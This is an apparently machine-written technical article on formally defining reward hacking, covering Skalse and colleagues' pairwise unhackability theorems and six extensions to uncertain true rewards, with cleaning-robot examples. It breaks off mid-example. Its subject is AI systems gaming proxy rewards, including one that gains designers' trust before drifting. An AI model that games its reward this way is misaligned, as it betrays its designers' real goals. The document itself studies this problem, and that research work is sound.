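# Defining reward hacking when the true reward is uncertain: every, some or the average true reward

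## Reward hacking between one proxy and one true reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Designers choose a reward to encourage a certain behaviour, but sometimes the system finds a way to raise the score without that behaviour. This failure is called reward hacking. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. In such cases, the score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which would measure what the designers want.

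In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward, and they proved that very few proxies are unhackable on most sets of behaviours of interest. Their definition compares one proxy with one true reward. Designers often don't know the true reward and can at best name a set of rewards that contains it. Definitions for that case start from the pairwise one.

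### Policies, visit counts and return

The definition applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. At each step, the system is in one of finitely many states and takes one of finitely many actions. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and the first state is drawn from a starting distribution. A reward function assigns a number R(s,a) to taking action a in state s. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, where the reward at time t is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is below 1.

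Most of the mathematics uses visit counts. A policy's visit count f(s,a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with the same discounting as the return. The return is the sum of each visit count times the matching reward, written as the inner product R·f, so it is linear in the visit counts.

Skalse and colleagues use an environment small enough to work out by hand. It has states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1, whatever the current state. The process starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies. The last column of the table gives their returns if the four rewards, from left to right, are 0, 3, 2 and 1.2.

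| Policy | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, action 0 | State 1, action 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Switch every time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Visit counts are useful here because return is linear in them, but not in the action probabilities. Averaging the action probabilities of "always action 0" and "always action 1" gives a policy that picks each action half the time and has a return of 3.1. Averaging their visit counts instead gives the visit counts of a different policy, which stays put three times in four. Its return is 2.15, exactly halfway between the original policies' returns of 1 and 3.3.

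The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states, which gives one linear equation per state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the |S||A| visit counts can therefore vary in only n = |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. In the small environment, n is 2, and the four rows of the table are the corners of a quadrilateral in a plane. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states that, in general, the achievable visit counts fill a convex polytope, the many-dimensional analogue of a polygon, whose corners are the visit counts of deterministic policies.

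A step from one policy to another is the difference d between their visit counts, the second policy's minus the first's. The step is an improvement under a reward R if R·d is positive, which means the second policy has a higher return under R.

### Hackable, trivial and equivalent rewards

Two reward functions P and R form a hackable pair on a class of policies if they rank some two policies in the class in strictly opposite order. Equivalently, P·d > 0 and R·d < 0 for some step d between policies in the class. If no such step exists, the pair is unhackable. A pair can be unhackable even if one function ranks two policies as equal and the other does not.

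Two kinds of reward pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. In the first, at least one reward is trivial on the class of policies, meaning that it gives every policy in the class the same return, so it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the other reward. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent on the class, meaning that they rank all its policies identically. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

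The paper's cleaning robot example shows that a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable without being equivalent, at least when the choice of policies is small. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, so it has eight policies, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Let the proxy be [1,1,1], which counts rooms, and let the true reward be [1,1.5,2]. Under the true reward, the best single room is worth 2, pairs of rooms are worth between 2.5 and 3.5, and all three rooms are worth 4.5. Cleaning more rooms therefore always earns more true reward, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. The two are not equivalent, because the true reward is higher for cleaning only the kitchen than for cleaning only the attic, while the proxy is the same for both.

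If the kitchen's value rises so that the true reward is [1,1.5,3], the pair is hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 3. Leaving rooms out of the proxy can also make it hackable. If all three rooms are truly worth 1, the proxy [1,1,0] is unhackable, but [1,0,0] is hackable because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details one can safely omit; one has to compare all the sets of rooms.

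The definition is symmetric in P and R, even though only one of them is the optimisation target. If switching from one policy to another raises P and lowers R, switching back lowers P and raises R, so exchanging the roles of P and R doesn't change whether the pair is hackable. Unhackability is not transitive, however, because any two rewards are each unhackable against a trivial one, even if they are hackable against each other.

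### Why broad classes leave only trivial and equivalent pairs

When the true reward is [1,1.5,2], the proxy [1,1,1] becomes hackable once the robot can clean each room with any probability. Suppose the robot switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom one time in ten. Its expected proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.1, but its expected true reward falls from 2 to 1.15.

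Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Call a class of policies broad if it contains an open set, which means that one can vary some policy slightly in every direction and stay within the class. On a broad class, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent. The theorem holds for every environment of the kind described above in which the system can reach every state.

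The part about policies shows that a broad class contains steps in all n directions. Policies in an open set give every action some positive probability, so they visit every state. Dividing f(s,a) by the total visits to s then recovers the policy from its visit counts, so the map from these policies to visit counts is one-to-one. The map is also continuous and runs between two spaces of the same dimension n, so it sends open sets to open sets by invariance of domain, a theorem of topology. The visit counts of the class therefore include a small solid ball, within which one can move in any direction.

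For the part about vectors, let p and r be the projections of P and R onto those n dimensions. Whatever the projections leave out is perpendicular to every step and never affects a comparison, so a reward is trivial exactly when its projection is zero. Assume neither is. If r is a positive multiple of p, both rewards approve exactly the same steps and are equivalent. If it is not, consider the direction

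d = p/|p| − r/|r|.

The two unit vectors in this formula differ, so their inner product c is less than 1. Then p·d = |p|(1−c) is positive and r·d = |r|(c−1) is negative. The class contains a step in the direction d, perhaps a very short one, and that step raises the return under p and lowers the return under r, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues phrase the same argument with hyperplanes of equal return. Unless the hyperplanes of the two rewards coincide, one return rises and the other falls in the gap between them.

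Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by the angle between p and r, which is zero exactly when the rewards order all policies alike. Theorem 1 implies that no nonzero angle is small enough to rule out hacking, so a proxy a hundredth of a degree off is hackable on a broad class, as is one ninety degrees off.

Equivalent rewards can look quite different. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards order all policies identically exactly when three operations can turn the first into the second. The first operation is multiplication by a positive number. The second, S′-redistribution, moves reward between possible next states without changing the expected amount, so it matters only for rewards that depend on the next state. The third, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′)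 − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. In the two-state environment, setting Φ to 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1 changes the rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1.2 to 0, 4, 0 and 0.2, and lowers every return in the table by exactly 1.

Short statements of the theorem tend to leave out the exception for equivalent pairs. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, a pair of rewards can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of the two is constant. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the conference version, uses the same wording. Taken literally, this is false because a perfect copy of a non-constant true reward is unhackable against it, but the theorem in the body of the paper is correct.

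By Corollary 2, the theorem still applies if we ignore bad policies on the grounds that a competent learning algorithm will not end up with them. For every positive ε, the policies whose return is within ε of the best form a broad class, because return is continuous and so every policy close enough to an optimal one qualifies. The nearly deterministic policies, those that in each state give some action probability at least δ, also form a broad class for any δ below 1. By the same reasoning, the theorem applies to all policies within any small distance of a given one. However, it concerns only whether a bad step exists. Within a small neighbourhood of a policy all returns are close together, so a bad step can lower the true return only slightly.

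### Finite sets of policies

The opposite result holds for finite sets of policies. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, as they first stated it, applies to any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts. For every reward, there is then a second reward that is non-trivial, unhackable against the first and not equivalent to it. The set of all deterministic policies is one example, since a finite environment has only finitely many of them.

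The proof moves continuously from a reward R to its negative −R, which reverses every strict ranking. A ranking has to pass through a tie before it can reverse. At the first tie, no ranking has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable against R, but it ties policies that R ranks strictly. In the two-state environment, this happens when the first three rewards stay at 0, 3 and 2 and the fourth falls from 1.2 to 1. "Always action 0" and "stay put" then both have a return of 1, while the other two policies have returns of 3 and 5. The new reward is unhackable against the original on the four policies. When the fourth reward falls to 0.9, "stay put" drops below "always action 0", and the two rewards are hackable against each other.

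The argument works only if the first tie does not make the whole ranking trivial, and the original proof had a gap here. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, identified the gap and added the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, the difference between any two policies' visit counts is a multiple of a single vector v, and the sign of R·v determines the entire ranking. A second reward can then only give the same ranking, reverse it or tie all the policies, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, so the original statement fails for sets of two policies, the smallest case it claims to cover.

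If three policies do not lie on a common line, the steps between them include two that are independent. A trivial reward must be perpendicular to both, so the trivial rewards have at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards. They therefore cannot separate R from −R, just as a line cannot divide a room in two, and the path can go around them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats the error as a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions of the 2022 paper standing.

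How useful Theorem 2 is depends on which finite set of policies is chosen. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a set of exactly two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. Unhackability on this set guarantees that the second policy is no worse than the first under the true reward. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through. Theorem 2 also doesn't help with a learning algorithm that adjusts action probabilities by small amounts, since such an algorithm searches a broad class. Less is known about classes between finite and broad. Skalse and colleagues give two infinite classes that contain no open subset, and the same interesting pair of rewards is unhackable on one and hackable on the other.

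### A proof from gradients

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on both returns being linear over the same space of visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies planning inside a learned simulation, which requires a result that does not rely on this linearity. Two policies may rank in one order in the simulation and in the opposite order in the real world. The reward stays fixed, but the transition probabilities vary. Changing those probabilities changes the visit counts, and return is not linear in the probabilities.

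The paper therefore works with the action probabilities directly. For a fixed reward and fixed transition probabilities, return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, because it comes from solving a system of linear equations. Such functions are smooth, and their values on a small open region determine them everywhere. The paper then compares the gradients of the two returns, J₁ and J₂, which are their directions of steepest increase, at policies in the open set.

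Suppose that at some policy the gradients of J₁ and J₂ are nonzero and point in different directions. Then there is a direction v along which J₁ rises and J₂ falls. J₁ ranks the policy a short distance forward along v above the policy the same distance back, and J₂ ranks them in the opposite order.

The alternative is that the gradients point the same way wherever both are non-zero in the open set. By rigidity, they then do so at every policy that gives all actions positive probability. Along any path through these policies on which J₁ is constant, the derivative of J₂ is zero, so J₂ is constant too. Such a path connects any two of these policies with equal J₁, because the policies with a given J₁ form a flat slice of a convex body in visit-count space. Hence J₂ depends only on J₁ and increases with it, so the two returns are equivalent. Therefore, on a broad class, two non-trivial returns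 that are not equivalent always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, whether the returns differ in the reward or in the transition probabilities. Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper is a special case.

Skalse and colleagues present linearity as the key to their result. The newer argument uses linearity within each model to show that the slices are connected, but it does not need return to be linear in what varies between models. The impossibility is therefore harder to escape than the original proof suggests. The positive result for finite sets of policies, however, does not carry over. Suppose there are two states, and the reward is 1 whenever the number of the action matches the number of the state. A policy that always matches earns the maximum, and one that never matches earns nothing. If the process can start in either state, a policy that always takes action 0 falls strictly between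 them, whatever the transition probabilities. Every pair of transition models is then equivalent on these three policies. The path argument fails here because it relies on moving from a reward to its negative, and transition probabilities cannot be negated.

### How strict the definition is

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". It compares every pair of policies and makes no assumption about the route that training takes, because learning algorithms are unpredictable, often stop short of the best policy and sometimes jump to very different behaviour. The definition therefore includes changes of policy that no training run would make. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Moving from that policy to ordinary dishwashing raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the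 pair counts as hackable, although no robot would start from the first policy. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward, since a system could learn one early in training, gain its designers' trust and then lose the behaviour as optimisation continued.

They suggest several ways to relax the definition but develop none of them. One is to weight each sequence of policies by the probability that training runs through it. Another is to count the policies that the proxy misorders, which also requires an assumption about which policies training is likely to reach. The most concrete is a tolerance: a misordered pair of policies counts as hacking only if their true returns differ by more than some ε. For the proxy [1,1,1] and the true reward [1,1.5,3], the only misordering among the robot's eight policies lowers the true return by 0.5, so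 it doesn't count as hacking if the tolerance is 0.5. If the robot can act at random, the tolerance has to be 2, because the robot can clean the attic instead of the kitchen and add a tiny chance of cleaning the bedroom, which raises the proxy return slightly but lowers the true return by almost 2. A tolerance also makes the result depend on the units of the true reward, whereas the original definition depends only on how rewards order policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a stricter test for its own problem, requiring the gap to exceed ε under both models.

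Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, drew a true reward and a second reward at random in each, and used blends of the two as proxies. Theorem 1 implies that, apart from degenerate cases, every such proxy is hackable over the set of all policies. Yet the true return first rose and then fell with stronger optimisation of the proxy in 19.3% of the experiments. These were toy problems with random rewards, and the measure leaves out proxies that did harm from the start, so the figure is weak evidence of how often deployed systems go wrong. It does show that a yes-or-no definition misses most of what distinguishes a dangerous proxy from a tolerable one.

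Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the pairwise definition as "clearly too restrictive". They summarise it as requiring a proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling, which leaves out the potential shaping that the theorem also allows. Their main objection, which applies even with shaping allowed, is that the definition puts the negative of the true reward in the same category as a proxy that is almost right. A designer picks a proxy because it tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour, as average speed tracks good traffic flow while people drive normally. The negative of the true reward does not track it, so they would not call optimising it reward hacking. They instead require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and they define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and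 ending up with a lower true return than the base policy achieves.

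## Six ways to extend the definition to a set of true rewards

What designers know about the true reward usually fits many reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. If an expert behaves optimally, for example, the true reward must make the expert's policy optimal. If someone prefers one sequence of events to another, the true reward must give the preferred sequence at least as high a return. Further feedback can shrink the set of rewards that meet every constraint. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several rewards often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data. Writing a reward by hand also leaves the true reward uncertain.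 Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe a designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt and forgets that it might meet lava. Her tests would have gone the same way with any penalty for lava, so we can't infer from the reward she wrote which penalty she would want.

The rewards that remain possible form the admissible set. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes this set with linear inequalities, while *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Some researchers also assign each admissible reward a probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer these probabilities from the reward that the designer wrote, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward as a random variable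 from the start. Lazzati and Metelli assume no probabilities, so they plan against the worst admissible reward. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also contrasts averaging under a prior with bounding the loss whichever admissible reward is true.

Most of this work is about which policy to choose. A related question is whether a given proxy is safe to optimise. For that question, the pairwise definition can be extended to a set of admissible true rewards in at least six ways. The implications between the six are short deductions from the pairwise definition, not theorems from these papers.

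### The definitions in symbols and words

Let T be the admissible set and w(R) the prior probability of each reward R in T. The mean reward M is the sum of w(R)R over all R in T. The worst-case return W(f) of a policy with visit counts f is the smallest return R·f over all R in T. A step is an improvement under R if it raises R·f.

In the table, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ⇒ means "implies". R ranges over T, d over the steps between policies in the class, and f and g over the visit counts of those policies.

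| Definition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | ∀R ∀d: P·d > 0 ⇒ R·d ≥ 0 | The proxy is unhackable against every admissible reward. |
| Existential | ∃R ∀d: P·d > 0 ⇒ R·d ≥ 0 | The proxy is unhackable against at least one admissible reward. |
| Mean-reward | ∀d: P·d > 0 ⇒ M·d ≥ 0 | The proxy is unhackable against the average of the admissible rewards under the prior. |
| Probabilistic | Pr(∃d: P·d > 0 and R·d < 0) ≤ q | The prior probability that the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair is at most q. |
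| Common-harm | ∀d ∃R: P·d > 0 ⇒ R·d ≥ 0 | No step that the proxy approves lowers the return of every admissible reward at once. |
| Worst-case-return | ∀f ∀g: P·g > P·f ⇒ W(g) ≥ W(f) | No step that the proxy approves lowers the smallest return among the admissible rewards. |

A trivial proxy approves no step and so passes all six definitions, which are therefore interesting only for non-trivial proxies. If T contains a single reward and q is below 1, all six reduce to the pairwise definition. The same happens if T is finite and its members are all equivalent, because M and W then rank policies in the same order as the admissible rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that, when learning rewards from data, it is often unnecessary to single out the true reward, because all the plausible candidates might lead to the same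 outcome.

The cleaning robot shows how the definitions differ when the admissible rewards are not equivalent. Suppose the designer knows that the attic is worth 1 and the bedroom 1.5, but not whether the kitchen is worth 2 or 3. The admissible rewards are then A = [1,1.5,2] and B = [1,1.5,3]. Let w be the prior probability of B. The last column gives the returns under the mean reward when w is 1/2.

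| Rooms cleaned | [1,1,1] | A | B | [1,1.5,2.5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

In this example, the proxy is the room count [1,1,1] and the robot can choose only among these eight policies. A and B rank only one pair of policies in opposite orders. Cleaning only the kitchen is worse than cleaning the attic and bedroom under A, but better under B. The proxy ranks this pair as A does and, as shown earlier, is hackable only against B. The universal definition therefore fails and the existential definition holds. The proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair with probability w, so the probabilistic definition holds if w is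 at most q. This probability is over which reward is true, whereas Skalse and colleagues suggested counting misordered policies.

The universal definition requires unanimity. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) uses unanimity to represent the preferences of someone who cannot rank every pair of options, where x is at least as good as y exactly when every utility function in a set gives x at least as much utility as y. A designer with a set of admissible rewards is in this position and cannot rank the kitchen against the attic and bedroom. If the proxy ranks either one above the other, it forms a hackable pair with one of the admissible rewards. The proxy therefore passes the universal definition only if it gives equal value to any two policies that two admissible rewards rank in opposite orders.

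The mean-reward definition uses the reward M = [1,1.5,2+w]. Under M, cleaning only the kitchen has a return of 2+w, while cleaning the attic and bedroom has a return of 2.5. The definition holds exactly when w is at most 1/2, because the kitchen alone is then no better than the other two rooms together. We can treat M as an ordinary reward function because a weighted sum of returns is the return of the weighted-sum reward, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows. This requires the transition probabilities to be the same under every admissible reward, as the definitions here assume.

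The common-harm definition rules out any proxy that ranks one policy above another that has a higher return under every admissible reward. In Grand-Clément's terms, the second policy strictly Pareto dominates the first. The room count satisfies this definition because the step from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom lowers the return under B but raises it under A.

The worst-case-return definition also holds. Because A and B differ only in the value of the kitchen, B never gives a policy a lower return than A does, so the worst-case return is always the return under A. In general, W takes the minimum over admissible rewards once, for the whole return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider taking it separately at each time step, so that a different admissible reward can apply at each step. The total is then the return under a single reward that gives every state and action its lowest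 admissible value, so a definition based on it would again compare just two rewards.

### The order of the quantifiers

A definition depends both on the choice between "every" and "some" and on whether one picks the reward before or after searching for a bad step. The order matters only with "some", because ∀R ∀d and ∀d ∀R state the same condition. The existential definition requires a single admissible reward that no approved step lowers, whereas the common-harm definition requires only that, for each approved step, there is some admissible reward that the step does not lower, and this reward can differ between steps.

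Even with only three policies, a proxy can satisfy the common-harm definition but not the existential one. Suppose X, Y and Z have returns of 1, 2 and 3 under the proxy, 0, 5 and 4 under one admissible reward, and 3, 2 and 4 under the other. Moving from Y to Z lowers the return under the first reward, and moving from X to Y lowers it under the second. The proxy is therefore hackable under both rewards, so the existential definition fails. However, each of these moves raises the return under the other reward, and moving from X to Z raises the return under both, so the common-harm definition holds.

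Decision theorists draw the same distinction for choices under an uncertain probability. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, an option is maximal if, for each rival, some admissible probability, which may differ between rivals, gives the option at least as high an expected utility. An option is E-admissible if a single probability does this for every rival. E-admissibility is the stronger condition, just as the existential definition is stronger than the common-harm definition. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) adds that, under both criteria, narrowing the set of probabilities leaves fewer acceptable options. Similarly, narrowing the admissible set of true rewards can only reduce the number of proxies that pass the existential and common-harm definitions, and can only increase the number that pass the universal definition. Passing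 the existential definition is therefore least informative when the designer knows least about the true reward. If T contains all rewards, every proxy passes, because every proxy is unhackable against itself.

The order of quantifiers matters again when the designer chooses a proxy. The designer has to commit to one proxy without knowing which reward is true, so the useful claim is that one non-trivial proxy is safe for every true reward. The claim that each true reward has some safe proxy is trivial, because the true reward can serve as its own proxy. An example of Grand-Clément's shows how committing first can reduce the reward one can guarantee, though it concerns policies rather than proxies. There is one state with two actions, one of which has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. Someone who knows which is which can earn 1 at every step. A policy fixed in advance, which cannot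 respond to the rewards it collects, can guarantee an average of only 1/2, by choosing at random.

To negate a definition, one swaps ∀ and ∃ without changing their order and replaces the implication with its violation, P·d > 0 and R·d < 0. Each definition then fails in its own way:

- The universal definition fails if one approved step lowers the return of one admissible reward.
- The existential definition fails if every admissible reward has an approved step that lowers its return. These steps may all be different.
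- The common-harm definition fails if a single approved step lowers the returns of all admissible rewards.
- The mean-reward definition fails if an approved step lowers the return under M, even if it raises the return under some admissible rewards.
- The probabilistic definition fails if the rewards that form a hackable pair with the proxy have a total prior probability above q.
- The worst-case-return definition fails if, for some approved step, an admissible reward gives the new policy a lower return than any admissible reward gives the old one.

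The universal definition is therefore much easier to refute than the existential one, because one bad step for one reward in T is enough, whereas refuting the existential definition requires a bad step for every reward in T.

### Order of strength

Suppose T is finite and each of its members has positive prior probability. The universal definition then implies the existential, mean-reward and worst-case-return definitions, and each of those three implies the common-harm definition.

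To prove the first part, take any step from f to g that the proxy approves. Under the universal definition, R·g ≥ R·f for every R in T. The existential definition follows because T has at least one member. Multiplying each inequality by w(R) and summing gives M·g ≥ M·f, the mean-reward condition. For the worst-case return, every R·f is at least W(f), so every R·g is too, including the smallest, W(g).

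For the second part, suppose the common-harm definition fails. Then some approved step from f to g lowers the return of every admissible reward. This step makes the proxy hackable against every one of these rewards, so the existential definition fails. A weighted average of negative changes is negative, so the mean-reward definition fails too. Let R₀ be an admissible reward with the smallest return at f. Then W(g) ≤ R₀·g < R₀·f = W(f), so the worst-case return falls and the worst-case-return definition also fails.

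The probabilistic definition's place in this order depends on q. At q = 0 it coincides with the universal definition, because every reward in T has positive weight and the probability of a hackable pair is therefore zero only when every reward is safe. The definition becomes weaker as q rises. For the same reason, the probability is below 1 exactly when at least one reward is safe, which is what the existential definition requires. The probabilistic definition therefore coincides with the existential one when q is at least 1 minus the smallest prior weight but still below 1. At q = 1 it excludes nothing.

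Both assumptions are needed. If the prior gives some reward no weight, the probability of a hackable pair can be zero while the universal definition fails. If T is infinite, there may be no smallest return, and the natural substitute for W is the greatest lower bound of the returns. Suppose a step changes the return under the nth reward from 2/n to 1/n, for every positive integer n. Every return falls, but the greatest lower bound stays at 0, so the worst-case-return definition no longer implies the common-harm definition.

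### Cleaning each room with any probability

The room count passed most of the definitions because the robot had only eight policies. Suppose the robot can instead clean each room with any probability. It starts by cleaning only the bedroom, with probability 0.5, and then switches to cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6. The switch raises the expected room count from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the return under both A and B from 0.75 to 0.6.

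The common-harm definition fails, so the stronger universal, existential, mean-reward and worst-case-return definitions fail too. The probability of a hackable pair is 1, so the probabilistic definition fails for every q below 1. These definitions fail because the room count ignores the difference in value between the attic and the bedroom. The designer knows that difference exactly, so uncertainty about the kitchen plays no part.

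The next table compares three proxies when w = 1/2. The first verdict in each cell is for the eight deterministic policies, and the second is for policies that can clean with any probability.

| Definition | Proxy [1,1,1] | Proxy A | Proxy [1,1.5,2.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | fails / fails | fails / fails | holds / fails |
| Existential | holds / fails | holds / holds | holds / fails |
| Mean-reward | holds / fails | holds / fails | holds / holds |
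| Common-harm | holds / fails | holds / holds | holds / holds |
| Worst-case-return | holds / fails | holds / holds | holds / fails |
| Probability of a hackable pair | 1/2 / 1 | 1/2 / 1/2 | 0 / 1 |

On the deterministic policies, [1,1.5,2.5] passes every definition because it ties the only pair of policies that A and B rank in opposite orders. A small change to the kitchen value would break the tie. At 2.4, the proxy would rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen and be hackable against B, and at 2.6 it would rank the kitchen higher and be hackable against A.

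When the robot can act at random, the pairwise theorem rules out such ties, and a proxy is safe only against rewards equivalent to it. Proxy A is safe against A, so it passes the existential definition. It also passes the worst-case-return definition, since the worst-case return in this example is the return under A. It fails the mean-reward definition because cleaning the bedroom 0.75 more and the kitchen 0.5 less raises the return under A by 0.125 and lowers the return under the mean reward by the same amount.

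The proxy [1,1.5,2.5] is the mean reward, so it passes the mean-reward definition. The reverse of the last step, which trades the bedroom for the kitchen, raises the proxy return by 0.125 and lowers the return under A by 0.125, so the worst-case return falls. This step doesn't lower the return under B, but cleaning the bedroom 0.9 more and the kitchen 0.5 less lowers it by 0.15 while raising the proxy return by 0.1. The proxy therefore fails the existential definition, because for each admissible reward some step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. No single step does this for both rewards, because the proxy return would fall if the returns under A and B both fell.

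These results also show that the mean-reward definition neither implies nor follows from the existential or the worst-case-return definition. Those two don't imply each other either. With random cleaning, the proxy B passes the existential definition because B is admissible, but fails the worst-case-return definition because it is hackable against A. In the example with X, Y and Z, the proxy fails the existential definition but passes the worst-case-return definition, because the worst-case returns of 0, 2 and 4 rise with the proxy. The common-harm definition is weaker than all three. With random cleaning, any weighted average of A and B passes it, including [1,1.5,2.25], which fails the other three.

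According to *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, maximality and E-admissibility coincide when mixtures of options are available. The existential and common-harm definitions still classify [1,1.5,2.5] differently, even though the robot can mix its policies, because that result also requires the set of admissible probabilities to include their mixtures. The set containing only A and B includes no mixtures of the two rewards. If the designer thought the kitchen could be worth anything from 2 to 3, [1,1.5,2.5] would itself be admissible and would pass the existential definition.

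## Unhackable against every admissible true reward

On a broad class of policies, a non-trivial proxy can be unhackable against every reward in the admissible set T only if all the non-trivial rewards in T are equivalent, so the designer must already know how the true reward ranks policies. On a finite set of policies, this condition is easier to meet, but some pairs of admissible rewards still rule out every non-trivial proxy. These results follow from the pairwise theorems of Skalse and colleagues.

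### Two admissible rewards are enough

On a broad class, a non-trivial proxy P satisfies the universal definition exactly when it is equivalent to every non-trivial reward in T. If P satisfies the definition, it is unhackable against each of these rewards, so by Theorem 1 it is equivalent to each of them. Conversely, if P is equivalent to each of them, it is unhackable against them. It is also unhackable against any trivial reward in T, because a trivial reward never ranks one policy above another.

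Now suppose T contains two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent. A non-trivial proxy would pass only if it ranked all policies as both rewards do, which is impossible, so only trivial proxies pass. Even one of the two rewards fails as a proxy, because it is hackable against the other.

This condition can also be stated geometrically, using the projection of each reward onto the n dimensions in which visit counts can vary. A non-trivial proxy passes exactly when every admissible reward's projection is either zero or a positive multiple of the proxy's own. The condition is the same for every broad class of policies, so a proxy that fails on the set of all policies also fails on the set of nearly optimal ones.

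The designer can still be uncertain about the scale of the true reward, since [1,1.5,2] and [2,3,4] rank all policies identically, and about which potential shaping has been added to it. But if the cleaning robot can clean each room with any probability, she has to know the relative values of the rooms exactly. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen either 2 or 2.01, no non-trivial proxy is unhackable against both true rewards.

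Ordinary feedback cannot remove this much uncertainty. Suppose the designer compares finitely many pairs of policies, and the true reward ranks each pair strictly. Every reward close enough to the true one ranks these pairs the same way, so T contains a small ball of rewards around the true one. More comparisons shrink the ball but never reduce it to a point. If n is at least 2, some rewards in the ball are not equivalent to each other, so the universal definition rules out every non-trivial proxy.

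Judgements of exact indifference are more informative. If the designer is indifferent between always cleaning the attic, cleaning the bedroom two times in three and cleaning the kitchen half the time, and she prefers a clean attic to a dirty one, then the true reward must be a positive multiple of [1,1.5,2]. In general, n−1 independent indifferences and one strict preference are enough to determine the reward up to a positive multiple. However, people can rarely say that two options are exactly equal in value, and a small error in the judgement would give the designer the wrong reward.

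### A proof from disputed steps

Another proof shows which steps cause the failure. A step is disputed if it raises the return under one admissible reward and lowers it under another. As shown earlier, a proxy P that passes the universal definition must give the same return to any two policies that admissible rewards rank in opposite orders, so P·d is zero for every disputed step d.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the projections of two non-trivial admissible rewards that are not equivalent. The direction d = r₁/|r₁| − r₂/|r₂|, used to prove Theorem 1, is disputed because r₁·d is positive and r₂·d is negative. Both inequalities still hold after a small change in d, so for a small enough ε, the direction d + εe is also disputed for every unit vector e along one of the n axes.

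A broad class contains short steps in all these directions. The proxy must give zero value to d and to each d + εe, and therefore to the difference, εe. Its projection then has no component along any axis, so the proxy is trivial.

The cleaning robot shows how few policies this takes. Let the admissible rewards again be A = [1,1.5,2] and B = [1,1.5,3], and consider four policies:

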